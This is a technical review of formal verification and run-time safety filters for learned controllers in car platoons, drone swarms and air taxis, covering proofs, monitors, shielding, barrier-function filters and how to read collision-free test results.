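In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied the approach to a car whose network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. They wrote the model in differential dynamic logic, whose programs can contain both decisions and differential equations. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of program α.

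Their program is a loop. In each round, the other car picks any acceleration within its limits, the controlled car may pick a new command, and both cars then move according to their equations of motion. The controlled car must get its turn at least every T seconds, but the interval can vary between rounds. Its braking can also vary, as long as it never falls below the guaranteed rate b.

The collision proof uses the stopping relation of Loos and colleagues as an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every round of the loop preserves. The invariant serves the same purpose as a hand-written control barrier function. T and the braking rates appear as symbols, so nobody has to repeat the proof for a car with different brakes.

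A technique called ModelPlex turns the rules into a monitor, which is a formula that takes the measured state and the proposed command and is true if the proof allows that command. For example, suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s, the follower can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², the leader can brake at 6 m/s², and T is 0.5 s. The monitor then accepts these commands:

| Gap between the cars | Accepted commands |
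|---|---|
| Above 31.0 m | Accelerate, hold speed, brake |
| 22.9 to 31.0 m | Hold speed, brake |
| 10.4 to 22.9 m | Brake |
| Below 10.4 m | Outside the invariant: full braking may not prevent a collision |

The threshold for holding speed equals the safe gap from the braking formula in the first section, with T as the delay.

Prebet and colleagues describe three uses of the monitor. The VeriPhy system replaces a rejected command with a fallback, which is braking when the other car is ahead. Justified speculative control instead takes the command that the network rates highest among those the monitor accepts. In the third use, a solver checks before deployment whether the network's command satisfies the monitor in every state where the invariant holds. If it does, the proof that rules out collisions applies to the network itself for unlimited time. The formula contains squares of speeds,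 which most network verifiers can't handle, so Prebet and colleagues used their own tool, NCubeV.

### What the check found in two networks

The first network was trained in the simulator's default traffic, where it performed without fault, but NCubeV found 14,917 regions of the state space where the network gives commands that the monitor rejects. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in default traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

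Cars in the default traffic rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn about emergency stops. In 1,000 random runs with an emergency stop ahead and the weakest permitted brakes, it crashed 996 times, although timely braking would have prevented a crash in every run. There were no crashes with either kind of monitor.

Prebet and colleagues made training harsher for the second network by giving the other cars a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step. This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with emergency stops. NCubeV still found 11,059 regions with forbidden commands, and simulations from them produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. These counts do not measure how often a policy crashes in ordinary use, and the two checks covered different numbers of cars, so the counts cannot be used to rank the networks. But they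 show that a network can complete 1,000 runs without a crash and still fail thousands of times from starting states that the rules permit.

Neither network passed, so the collision proof covers only the cars with a monitor. The monitor in the experiments was written in Python and did not use VeriPhy's machine-checked translation into executable code. A real vehicle would need that translation for the full guarantee.

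### When the model and the simulator disagree

Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator did not match the written specification they had based their model on. In the networks supplied with the case study, the "brake" command lowered a target speed in steps of 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. A proof that assumes braking slows the car does not apply to such a network, so Prebet and colleagues trained new networks that command the acceleration directly.

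The simulator still differed from the specification. It always gave the car its full braking power, although the specification allows less, and it occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. Those speeds would have switched off the second kind of monitor, so Prebet and colleagues widened the monitor's limits.

In 221 of the crashes found with the second network, the car would have crashed even with full braking from the start, which the theorem rules out. The simulator's coarse time step caused this conflict. With finer steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but in almost all of the 221 cases the car still crashed under the network's own commands. In this study, the specification made it possible to determine whether the model or the simulator was right. Without a specification, an engineer who finds such a conflict cannot tell which one to correct.

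### From one learned car to a platoon

The two-car theorem holds whatever the car ahead does within its limits, so that car could also run a network. Each neighbouring pair in a platoon therefore fits the two-car model, and the argument by Loos and colleagues extends the result to platoons of any length. If all followers run the same network and have the same limits, the network needs to be checked only once.

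The main thing missing is a network that passes the check. Finding one becomes harder as policies grow, because NCubeV's running time rises exponentially with network size.

The check would also have to change. The network can receive data on up to three cars beyond the one directly ahead, and Prebet and colleagues assumed that each car ahead is slower than the one in front of it, which keeps those cars from running into each other. But when a platoon brakes, the cars at the front slow down first, which reverses this order. A platoon check could instead assume that each pair of cars ahead satisfies the stopping relation, which the proof for that pair would guarantee.

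A separate theorem in the same paper covers a car approaching from behind, which the controlled car escapes by accelerating. A car in the middle of a platoon can't brake for the car ahead and accelerate away from the car behind at the same time, so the platoon proof has to make each follower responsible for the gap in front of it, as Loos and colleagues do.

Even then, each car would need the full gap from the braking formula to hold its speed. Radio updates could shorten the reaction time, but the controller needs a timeout that limits how long it relies on the last message. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) studies the choice of timeout. A longer timeout makes it more likely that an update arrives in time, but it reduces the acceleration that the car can safely use. Sensor errors and brakes that respond gradually,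 which neither collision proof includes, would lengthen the gaps further.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Braking rules follow from mechanics, but no such rules exist for drones that have learned their own code for messages. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) approximate the network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, and then verify the tree.

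Their drones move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells and have up to 200 steps to capture three fixed targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and it broadcasts one of 128 possible messages to drones within 8 cells. The method has four stages:

1. Choose features. The researchers define 50 quantities, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received. Trees that used only the raw observations matched the network in 78.2% of decisions.
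2. Build the trees. An algorithm fits a tree for each drone to 100,000 recorded decisions. With five drones, each tree has about 1,800 questions and matched the network in 97.9% of 20,000 separate test decisions.
3. Translate them. A program converts the trees into Markov chains, models in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities, for the model checker PRISM.
4. Compute the probabilities. PRISM analyses two drones at a time, and the method adds up the collision probabilities of all pairs.

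Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 properties for five drones, of which five concerned safety, six progress and seven cooperation. All five safety properties passed, as did 11 of the other 13. They then estimated six of the properties for the original network from 10,000 simulated episodes. The table gives five of these estimates.

| Property | Requirement | Tree, computed | Network, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
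| Some drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| All drones keep a minimum distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones capture all targets in time | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The computed values are not strict bounds even for the trees. PRISM analyses each pair of drones using statistical models of the other drones, estimated from 1,000 recorded runs. Adding up the pairs' probabilities can't underestimate the total if each one is right, but any errors in them add up too. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that with seven drones these errors could total 1.68 percentage points, which is more than the entire 1% limit, although they say the total remains well below it.

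### Why 97.9% agreement is not enough

Five drones make up to 1,000 decisions in an episode of 200 steps. Suppose that 0.3% of full-length episodes contain a collision, each caused by a single bad decision. About one decision in 333,000 then causes a collision, so a sample of 20,000 decisions would probably contain no such decision. A tree could choose a safe action in every state where the network's choice causes a collision, and still agree with the network on 99.9997% of decisions.

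Farooq and Iqbal report that only 7% of the disagreements occur when a drone is within two cells of another, and argue that this explains why the safety results transfer well. But the tree and the network disagree on 2.1% of decisions, so disagreements at close range make up about 0.15% of all decisions, or one or two in every full-length episode. Farooq and Iqbal do not report how common close encounters are. If 1% of decisions occur at close range, the tree differs from the network in about 15% of those.

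Farooq and Iqbal also give a worst-case bound on the network's collision probability, which is the tree's collision probability plus the number of steps multiplied by the disagreement rate. This comes to 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. They acknowledge that the bound is uninformative, because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the bound within the 1% limit, the disagreement rate would have to be at most 0.007/200, or about one decision in 29,000. With five drones it would have to be lower still, because any of them can deviate from its tree.

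The evidence about the network therefore comes from the simulations, in which it collided in about 20 of the 10,000 episodes. That estimate does not depend on the tree. The tree is useful for explaining the policy's decisions and for recomputing the probabilities with other starting positions, though any new result would again need simulations of the network. The network did slightly better than the tree on the three safety properties compared, but nothing in the method ensures that it will always be at least as safe as the tree.

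The starting positions also need clarification. Farooq and Iqbal describe them as uniformly random on the grid. If five drones were placed independently at random, at least two would share a cell at the start in about 2.5% of episodes, far more than the reported 0.3%. Any given drone would start out of radio range of all the others in at least 19% of episodes, yet the computed probability that the group stays connected throughout is 94.3%. The actual starting positions must be more restricted, or the model must differ from its description in some other way. The definition of a collision also requires two drones to occupy the same cell, so it leaves out neighbours that swap cells and pass through each other.

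The networks that choose from a fixed set of messages were much easier to imitate than those that send lists of continuous numbers, for which the trees reached only 85 to 86% agreement. This should help designers, because using a fixed set did not visibly reduce performance. All the policies completed their task in 70 to 74% of episodes.

### Learning within limits from an abstract model

A trained policy can be hard to imitate accurately, so another option is to set constraints before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) begins with an abstract Markov decision process, a coarse model of the task in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. For patrolling robots, such a model might contain rooms and corridors but no exact positions. A model checker calculates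 the risks of different plans, and the engineer selects one that meets the safety, reliability and performance requirements. The robots then learn the detailed task while the plan restricts their actions. Riley (2023) develops this work in a doctoral thesis, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the abstract model. Suppose a plan sends robots through a hazardous room 20 times, each visit has a 1% chance of damage, and the requirement allows a total risk of 20%. The plan passes because its total risk is 18%. If the real chance is 2% per visit, the total risk is 33%, and the robots violate the requirement even if they follow the plan exactly. The abstract model also leaves out anything below its level of detail, such as two robots meeting in a doorway. Riley and colleagues therefore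 claim that the risk of violations in the detailed task is greatly reduced, not eliminated.

### Covering any number of identical agents

Model checking takes longer as groups grow. The tree method took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven. A cutoff would remove this limit. It is a group size at which checking a property settles it for systems with any number of agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, note that verifying a property for every group size is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. They define a class of systems for which a cutoff can be established and apply the technique to an example with robots.

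Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extend this kind of result to agents with neural networks. The agents are identical, and each uses a network to interpret its situation and hand-written rules to determine which actions it may take. To check a property of m agents in a group of any size, Kouvaros and colleagues keep those m agents and replace all the others with one abstract agent, which records only which states contain at least one of the agents it replaces. A property that must hold in every run holds for all group sizes exactly when it holds in this abstract system and in a system of m agents. The method covers only a fixed number of time steps, because the problem is undecidable for such agents when the number of steps is unlimited.

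The test case is a game about guarding a colony. An agent has up to 4 health points and starts with 3. It loses 2 points by guarding and regains 1 by resting, but if nobody guards, everyone loses 3. A network with two layers of four neurons determines whether the agent volunteers for guard duty, using only the agent's health as input.

Kouvaros and colleagues proved that two agents can survive for two steps in a group of any size, and for three to five steps in any group of at least three. This means that at least one possible run keeps the two agents alive, whereas a safety claim has to hold in every run. When they checked survival in every run, the property failed after a single step. The hand-written rules allow volunteers to rest, and if they all do, everyone loses all 3 points, so the failure is not evidence about the quality of the network. Even in this small game, one check took 37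 minutes and others exceeded the one-hour limit.

A robot swarm does not fit this model easily. Agents in the model can tell which actions others took in each step, but not which agents took them or how many did. They also all start in the same state, so if the state included position, every robot would start in the same place unless the model added a step to spread them out. On a grid of 400 cells, the abstract agent would have about 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states. No policy can keep 401 drones in separate cells of that grid, so a collision proof for any number of drones also needs a limit on how densely they fly.

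*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents methods that can verify some properties over unlimited time for agents whose networks have memory. The methods were tested on single-agent and multi-agent benchmark environments. In *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems*, Gutierrez (2026) writes that the formal foundations are still limited for groups of agents that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. For learned platoons, the two-car rules are a more direct way to cover any number of vehicles.

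## Correcting unsafe actions while the vehicles run

Safety filters, which change a policy's unsafe commands at run time, are attractive for groups whose networks are too large or too numerous to verify. The monitors for the neural highway car were such filters, and they prevented crashes even though the network itself had failed verification.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways of changing a policy's action. Suppose the policy selects an acceleration of 2 m/s², but only accelerations up to 0.5 m/s² are safe.

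- Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so it can pick only from values up to 0.5.
- Replacement discards the unsafe choice and substitutes a safe action, often a fixed backup manoeuvre such as full braking.
- Projection solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe action closest to the proposed one, which is 0.5.

Each method needs a check that accepts an action only if every state it can lead to is safe and also has an acceptable action. If the vehicle starts in a state with an acceptable action, it then has one at every later step. A sound check may still reject some safe actions.

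The filtered system is therefore safe whatever action the policy outputs, and a developer can retrain the network without repeating the proof. The policy itself remains unverified, so the guarantee no longer holds if someone switches off the filter or if the vehicle moves in a way that the filter's model excludes.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms. None of the methods allowed a safety violation, and replacement performed best on average despite being simple. But these tests included no other vehicles, and in a group, which actions are safe for one vehicle depends on what the others do.

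### When no safe action is left

Projection filters often use a control barrier function (CBF), the kind of certificate described earlier, and limit how fast its value h can fall. The filter's optimisation has a solution only if a single command within the vehicle's limits satisfies all the conditions.

In the earlier example, robots on a rail must keep their centres at least 0.5 m apart, and each can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². Suppose one robot stands still between two neighbours, each 1.25 m away and approaching at 1 m/s. With h = g − 0.5 − w²/4 and α = 1 per second, h is 0.5 for both pairs. To meet the condition, the two robots in each pair must have accelerations away from each other that add up to at least 1 m/s².

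Let u be the middle robot's acceleration, with positive values pointing right. If the neighbours keep their speed, the left one requires u ≥ 1 and the right one requires u ≤ −1. The robot can satisfy either condition alone, but not both. After 0.75 s, the neighbours are 1 m apart, and from then on the robot cannot stay 0.5 m away from both. A pairwise check would have accepted the starting state, because h is positive for both pairs. The robots can avoid a collision only if the neighbours help. If both neighbours brake at 1 m/s² and the middle robot stays where it is, they stop 0.75 m from it.

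A filter can also have no solution with only one obstacle if its CBF ignores braking distance, as the first function in the earlier rail example does. Suppose the filter runs ten times a second and lets the distance to a stopped car shrink by at most a fraction λ = 0.1 per step. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m per step, so the filter lets it keep its speed until the distance is 13.9 m. The car can't stop in time from there, because braking at 6 m/s² takes 16.1 m.

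If the optimisation has no solution, a filter can relax the conditions or trigger an emergency stop, but neither is guaranteed to keep the vehicles safe. A filter therefore needs recursive feasibility, meaning that if it has a safe action now, it will have one at every later step.

### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

One way to obtain this property is to ensure at every step that a backup manoeuvre would still work. Before executing a command, model predictive shielding simulates one step of the policy followed by full braking, and accepts the command if the vehicle would stop without a collision. The alternative is to compute a shield in advance from requirements written in temporal logic. According to *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, such shields become overly cautious for groups of agents and are hard to compute in complex environments.

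*MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) extends model predictive shielding to several robots. Its algorithm switches only the endangered robots to braking, whereas treating the group as one large robot would make them all brake whenever one was in danger. It then repeats the simulation, because a braking robot can get in the way of another. If this search stalls, all the robots brake, which is safe because the previous step's check showed that braking would work.

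The tests used three or four simulated robots with three or four obstacles, over 500 episodes. With four robots and four obstacles, the learned policy alone avoided collisions less than half of the time, although it had been trained with a penalty for collisions. With the shield, no robot collided in any episode. Three robots reached their goals almost as often as without the shield, but with four robots the success rate fell substantially. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to robots meeting more often, which made them brake and miss their goals. Their proof requires central control and a simulation that predicts the robots' motion exactly.

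### Training vehicles to avoid conflicts among three

In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) address the conflict in the rail example mainly through training. Their filter uses a CBF that they calculate in advance for two vehicles. For each relative state, the CBF gives the closest distance the pair would reach if both did their best to avoid each other, minus the required distance. The filter is exact for two vehicles, and computing the underlying function for a pair of air taxis took less than an hour.

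Collision avoidance that works for each pair of vehicles can fail when a third is present. In one example, an air taxi flies towards two others that are about 1.3 and 1.4 km away. Each pair could avoid a collision on its own, but when all three try, they still come closer than the required distance. Researchers call such states "leaky corners", and no practical method finds all of them. Air taxis are especially vulnerable because they cannot stop in the air, and in this model their minimum speed is 30 m/s.

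The method has three layers:

1. The policy learns to avoid having more than one other vehicle within a conflict range. Outside this range, a vehicle can avoid another even if the other makes the worst possible move.
2. If several vehicles are nearby, a prioritisation step selects the one with the lowest CBF value, which is the most urgent.
3. The filter changes the policy's command to avoid that vehicle. The two vehicles of a pair solve the same optimisation problem, so each can work out what the other should do.

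Prioritisation does not remove the conflict. Suppose all three policies in the rail example propose zero acceleration, and the middle robot gives priority to its left neighbour. The filter divides the required 1 m/s² equally, so the middle robot accelerates to the right at 0.5 m/s² and the left neighbour brakes at 0.5 m/s². The right neighbour also brakes at 0.5 m/s², because its filter assumes the middle robot will accelerate to the left. Instead, both robots accelerate to the right at the same rate, so their relative acceleration is 0 rather than the required 1 m/s².

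Training is meant to keep vehicles out of such situations. It penalizes a vehicle only when at least two others are within the conflict range, and the penalty grows as they come closer and approach faster. The filter is off for the first half of training so that the policy can explore. It then switches on, with a required distance that grows gradually from zero.

In simulation, Choi and colleagues trained policies with four drones and tested them with eight, over 25 episodes. With their method, all drones reached their goals and none came too close to another. Drones were too close in 9.1% of the recorded data with a competing learned method, and in 8.8% with a hand-designed CBF filter. The methods had differed little with four drones.

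They also flew three real drones through two shared waypoints. The drones finished in 12.95 s with the layered method but took 25.29 s with a policy trained without the filter. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from the others, so that drone missed a waypoint and had to turn back. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and one laptop ran all three policies.

The air-taxi simulations used routes over the San Francisco Bay Area and a required separation of 1,500 feet (about 460 m). "Too close" is the percentage of recorded data in which two aircraft were closer than this separation. "Conflicts" is the percentage in which several aircraft were within the conflict range.

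| Scenario | Training | Mean travel time | Too close | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 aircraft merging | Without filter | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| | With filter | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| | With filter and conflict penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| 16 aircraft crossing | Without filter | 987.4 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| | With filter | 780.5 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| | With filter and conflict penalty | 660.8 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

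The full method cut travel times by a third in both scenarios, but it clearly reduced separation violations only when aircraft merged, and it never eliminated them. Choi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only pairs of vehicles, and that one vehicle's evasive manoeuvre may interfere with another's.

### Predicting until every vehicle stands still

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee obtain a guarantee for the whole group by combining simulated braking with projection. In their Backup-Horizon CBF (BH-CBF), every car's backup manoeuvre is to brake as hard as possible while steering along the middle of its route.

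At every step, the filter predicts how all the cars would move if they started this manoeuvre immediately, until they have all stopped. For cars travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 m/s², 26 steps of 0.1 s are enough. The backup value B is the smallest clearance in this prediction after subtracting the required margin, which is 10 cm between cars and 2 cm from a lane boundary. If B is not negative, the cars can stop without a collision and then stay still.

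The filter picks the command closest to the policy's proposal for which

next B ≥ (1 − λ)·B

Recursive feasibility follows by induction. If B is nonnegative, braking is allowed, because the cars then follow the path the filter has already predicted and B cannot fall. Any allowed command keeps B nonnegative, so braking remains allowed in the next state. Braking also satisfies the conditions for all pairs and lane boundaries at once, so the conditions never conflict.

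In the rail example, the backup plan is for both neighbours to brake while the middle robot stays where it is. Both stop 0.75 m from it, 0.25 m more than required, so the filter has a solution. The contradictory demands on u do not arise because each neighbour's filter ensures that it can still stop in time. The guarantee therefore fails if a neighbour has no such filter.

### Dividing a pair's condition between two cars

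The distance between two cars depends on both cars' commands, but each car should be able to compute its own command. An earlier decentralised filter let each car use half of the allowed decrease in clearance. This split is exact in continuous time, but over a step of 0.1 s the effects of the two movements interact, so the cars can together exceed the allowed decrease even if each stays within its half.

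Xu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the direction of measurement in advance. Each car broadcasts its state and route once per step, so both cars in a pair can compute the same two braking predictions and the direction in which the predicted outlines are closest. For every predicted instant, they then calculate a budget:

budget = predicted distance − required clearance − (1 − λ)·B

Each car may come closer to the other along the fixed direction than its braking prediction shows, by at most its share of the budget. The shares add up to one, and the car that has the other in front of it gets the larger share.

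For example, suppose the braking predictions of two cars come within 1.1 m of each other. With a required clearance of 0.1 m, B is 1 m, and with λ = 0.5 the budget is 0.5 m. If the cars' centres are now 10 m apart in the same lane, the rule gives 0.38 m to the car behind and 0.12 m to the car in front. Even if both cars use their full share, 0.6 m remains, which is the required clearance plus half of B.

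The optimisation uses a linear approximation of these conditions, so its result could violate them slightly. The filter therefore checks each result against the exact conditions. If the check still fails after up to three corrections, the car brakes.

### Comparison with other filters

Xu and colleagues tested the filters on ten deliberately unsafe policies from early in training. The simulations had sixteen cars on a roundabout or twelve at an intersection, with 60 one-minute runs per filter. In the table, a run "lost the guarantee" if the joint braking plan would have violated a required clearance at any step. A fallback means the filter switched a car to its backup manoeuvre.

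| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 car-steps | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | – |
| Four one-step CBF filters based on earlier work | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 each | – | 5 to 16 ms |
| BH-CBF with a one-step condition | 0.61 | 60 | – | 8 ms |
| Backup CBF with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 16 ms |
| BH-CBF with equal halves | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 14 ms |
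| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 12 ms |
| BH-CBF on a central computer | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 81 ms |
| BH-CBF | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 13 ms |

The filter prevented collisions because it looked ahead until the cars had stopped. It did so even when it approximated the cars' outlines, whereas a version that used the exact outlines but looked only one step ahead had collisions. The one-step filters had to relax their conditions in 18 to 59% of steps, and all their collisions followed a step in which no action met the conditions.

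Model predictive shielding was just as safe as BH-CBF, and almost as many cars reached their exits per second (1.18 compared with 1.20). Its drawback was more frequent fallbacks, which work out at one every 1.5 s per car on average, compared with one every 30 s for BH-CBF. The simpler method may be good enough for a developer who can accept frequent hard braking.

The decentralised filter also remained fast in heavier traffic, because cars then drive more slowly and have to consider only a few neighbours. With 50 cars, it took 8 ms per step on average, assuming each car has its own computer. The central version took longer than the available 100 ms with 20 or more cars.

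### The roundabout test

Xu and colleagues compared the filtered policies with human drivers, using recordings of 1,264 vehicles (1,213 cars and 51 vans) that drove 115 km in total at a roundabout near Aachen, Germany. In the simulation, they replaced every human-driven vehicle with a controlled one that entered at the same time and speed and followed the same route. The test therefore does not show how the filtered policies would behave among human drivers.

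No vehicle collided or touched a lane boundary, and the guarantee held in every run. The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 s, mostly because vehicles waited less before entering. Only 2.0% stopped at the entry, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers.

The policies also accepted much smaller gaps than human drivers did. They had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating vehicle 1.39 s away, while human drivers had the same chance at 3.89 s. The filter has no right-of-way rule, so it allows any entry it can certify as safe. In one case, the circulating vehicle had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The ride was also rougher, with a median jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) about four times that of the human drivers.

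The absence of collisions is weaker evidence than the distance suggests, because the simulator moved the vehicles with the same equations and time steps that the proof assumes. The test could reveal software errors, but not whether real cars behave as the proof requires.

### Which assumptions fail on a public road

Xu and colleagues state three assumptions. First, the vehicles follow the model, and the guarantee covers only the sampling instants. Second, the vehicles are safe and can still avoid collisions at the start, and this remains true when another vehicle appears. Third, all vehicles cooperate and share their states, routes and parameters over reliable radio without delay.

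The assumption of cooperation fails most clearly on public roads. Human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians do not broadcast their routes, and a filter cannot make them brake when the plan requires it. Xu and colleagues excluded the parts of the recordings with pedestrians and other road users they could not control, and they name mixed traffic as future work. Even between equipped vehicles, radio messages arrive late or get lost, as the measurements in the next section show. Two cars with different information may then calculate different budgets, and their shares no longer add up to a safe distance.

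New arrivals can also violate the proof's starting condition. If a driver pulls out of a side street and leaves an approaching car too little room to stop, the proof no longer applies.

The model is the easiest assumption to improve, and its errors matter at such small clearances. It assumes that acceleration changes instantly. At 50 km/h, a braking delay of 0.1 s adds 1.4 m to the stopping distance, 14 times the required clearance between cars. If a wet road reduces the braking rate from 6 to 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows by 8 m. Two cars can also touch between sampling instants, because each moves up to 1.4 m in that time. Longer clearances and lower assumed braking rates would help, but they would reduce the time saved.

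A filter can stop assuming that others will cooperate and instead prepare for the worst they might do. The two-car rules in the previous section do this for the car ahead, and Choi and colleagues describe a version of their filter that does it for any neighbour. Vehicles then need longer gaps, and in the rail example there would still be no way to escape. Developers therefore often make a weaker claim. Krasowski and colleagues explain that under "legal safety", an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count as a violation. An assessor should find out which claim a developer is making, because "provably safe" can mean either.

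### When a policy comes to rely on its filter

Training with a filter can leave a policy worse at driving without one. The filter prevents collisions, so the policy never receives the penalty for causing one. If the filter replaces many different unsafe actions with the same braking command, they all have the same result, and the policy cannot learn which was better. The policy may keep proposing unsafe actions because the filter always corrects them.

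The air-taxi results fit this explanation. Training with the filter but without the conflict penalty increased the share of conflicts in both scenarios. It also more than doubled the time aircraft spent too close together when their paths crossed. Adding the conflict penalty reversed the increase in violations and most or all of the increase in conflicts.

A policy can safely rely on the filter as long as the filter works. If the radio fails or another vehicle does not cooperate, the filter no longer guarantees safety, which then depends on the policy's own behaviour. Frequent corrections also slow the group down and can contribute to deadlock.

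Xu and colleagues reduce reliance on the filter partly through initial training, in which they run no filter but penalise commands that violate the BH-CBF condition. The resulting policies had 0.05 collisions per km on the map they were trained on, compared with 0.86 for policies trained with a common reward based on the time to collision. On an unfamiliar map, the policies trained with the BH-CBF penalty still had 0.59 collisions per km, so they still need the filter.

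For later training on a new map, they run the filter and subtract a penalty in proportion to how much it changes each command. They applied this to the ten unsafe policies on both maps. There were no collisions during this training, whereas training without a filter and with the time-to-collision reward caused 2.29 per km. The policies improved on every measure:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
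| Collisions per km with the filter off | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Commands changed by the filter | 13.7% | 6.1% |
| Fallbacks per 1,000 car-steps | 3.1 | 0.23 |
| Cars reaching their exit per second, filter off | 0.86 | 1.02 |

Krasowski and colleagues also found that a penalty for using the filter improved training. Choi and colleagues tried a similar penalty in their drone simulations, but their conflict penalty did better in most cases, particularly with more drones. Penalizing corrections teaches a policy to satisfy the filter, but a pairwise filter may be unable to resolve some situations, which the conflict penalty teaches the policy to avoid.

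An assessor can measure a policy's reliance on the safety filter with the filter on or off. With the filter on, the measure is the intervention rate, which is the share of commands that the filter changes. With the filter off, the software can still calculate each correction while the vehicle executes the policy's own command. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, call the size of these corrections the "CBF activation degree". At a simulated intersection, it was 1.3% for their best policy, whose reward included the CBF conditions. It was 1.9% for the best policy with a reward based on time to collision, and 10.0% for the best with a reward based on distance. Measuring with the filter off shows how the policy behaves without correction, but it belongs in simulation because the vehicles can collide.

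Neither measure has an accepted limit, and a percentage can make interventions seem rare. At ten commands per second, a rate of 6.1% means that the filter changes a command about every 1.6 s per car. An average can also hide a policy that needs no correction on an empty road and constant correction at a merge, so the assessor should ask for separate rates by traffic density and type of encounter, and for fallbacks to be counted separately from small corrections. If the rate rises in operation, the traffic may have changed from that in training.

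A low intervention rate does not prove that the policy is safe. After the additional training, the policies in the table still averaged one collision every 25 km without the filter. A policy can also keep its rate low by hardly moving the vehicles, so the rate is hard to interpret without travel times or the number of vehicles that reach their goals. The rate also depends on the filter's settings. A filter that permits B to fall to zero in one step intervenes later than one that permits a decrease of 10%, so a developer could lower the rate without changing the policy.

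## What collision-free simulations and field tests show

Tests can expose a false assumption behind a proof or a safety filter. If they find no failure, the strength of that evidence depends on how many runs the testers did and how they chose them.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. All n runs then succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

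p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n

| Independent runs without a failure | The failure rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The limit applies per run, however a run is defined. If a run is one encounter and a flight includes ten encounters, a failure rate of 2.1% per encounter would mean a failure in about 19% of flights.

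The limit also assumes one fixed policy and one fixed mix of situations. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained robot policies with a safety filter and then removed the filter. With local sensing, the policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. But those episodes covered 18 separately trained policies, with 100 episodes for each. The limit on their average failure rate is 0.17%, but the limit for any single policy is 3%. Developers who change a policy after a failure also have to start counting again.

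*LEARN* (2025) presents a learned policy for small drones and reports success rates for individual drones and for whole groups, based on 50 simulated trials per task. When eight drones crossed a field of obstacles, 97.5% of the drones arrived without a collision, but all eight did so in only 88% of trials. With 24 drones, 88% of the drones arrived without a collision, but all 24 did so in only 16% of trials. Fifty trials are too few for close comparisons. In a harder task, the policy succeeded in 24 trials (48%) and a hand-designed planner in 22 (44%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

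The number of crashes reported depends on the counting rule. *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (2026), which transfers drone policies from a simple simulator to a more detailed one, counts one crash for each drone involved, so a collision between two drones adds two. Contact that lasts several steps counts once, and contact with the floor in the first half second does not count. A paper that counts episodes with at least one collision would report different numbers for the same flights.

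### Searching for failures

Random testing is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop in one run out of 1,000, and the policy crashes in a tenth of those runs. Random testing produces a crash about once in 10,000 runs, while testing only emergency stops produces one about every ten runs. Testers can still calculate the overall crash rate by multiplying 0.001 by 0.1, provided they know how common emergency stops are.

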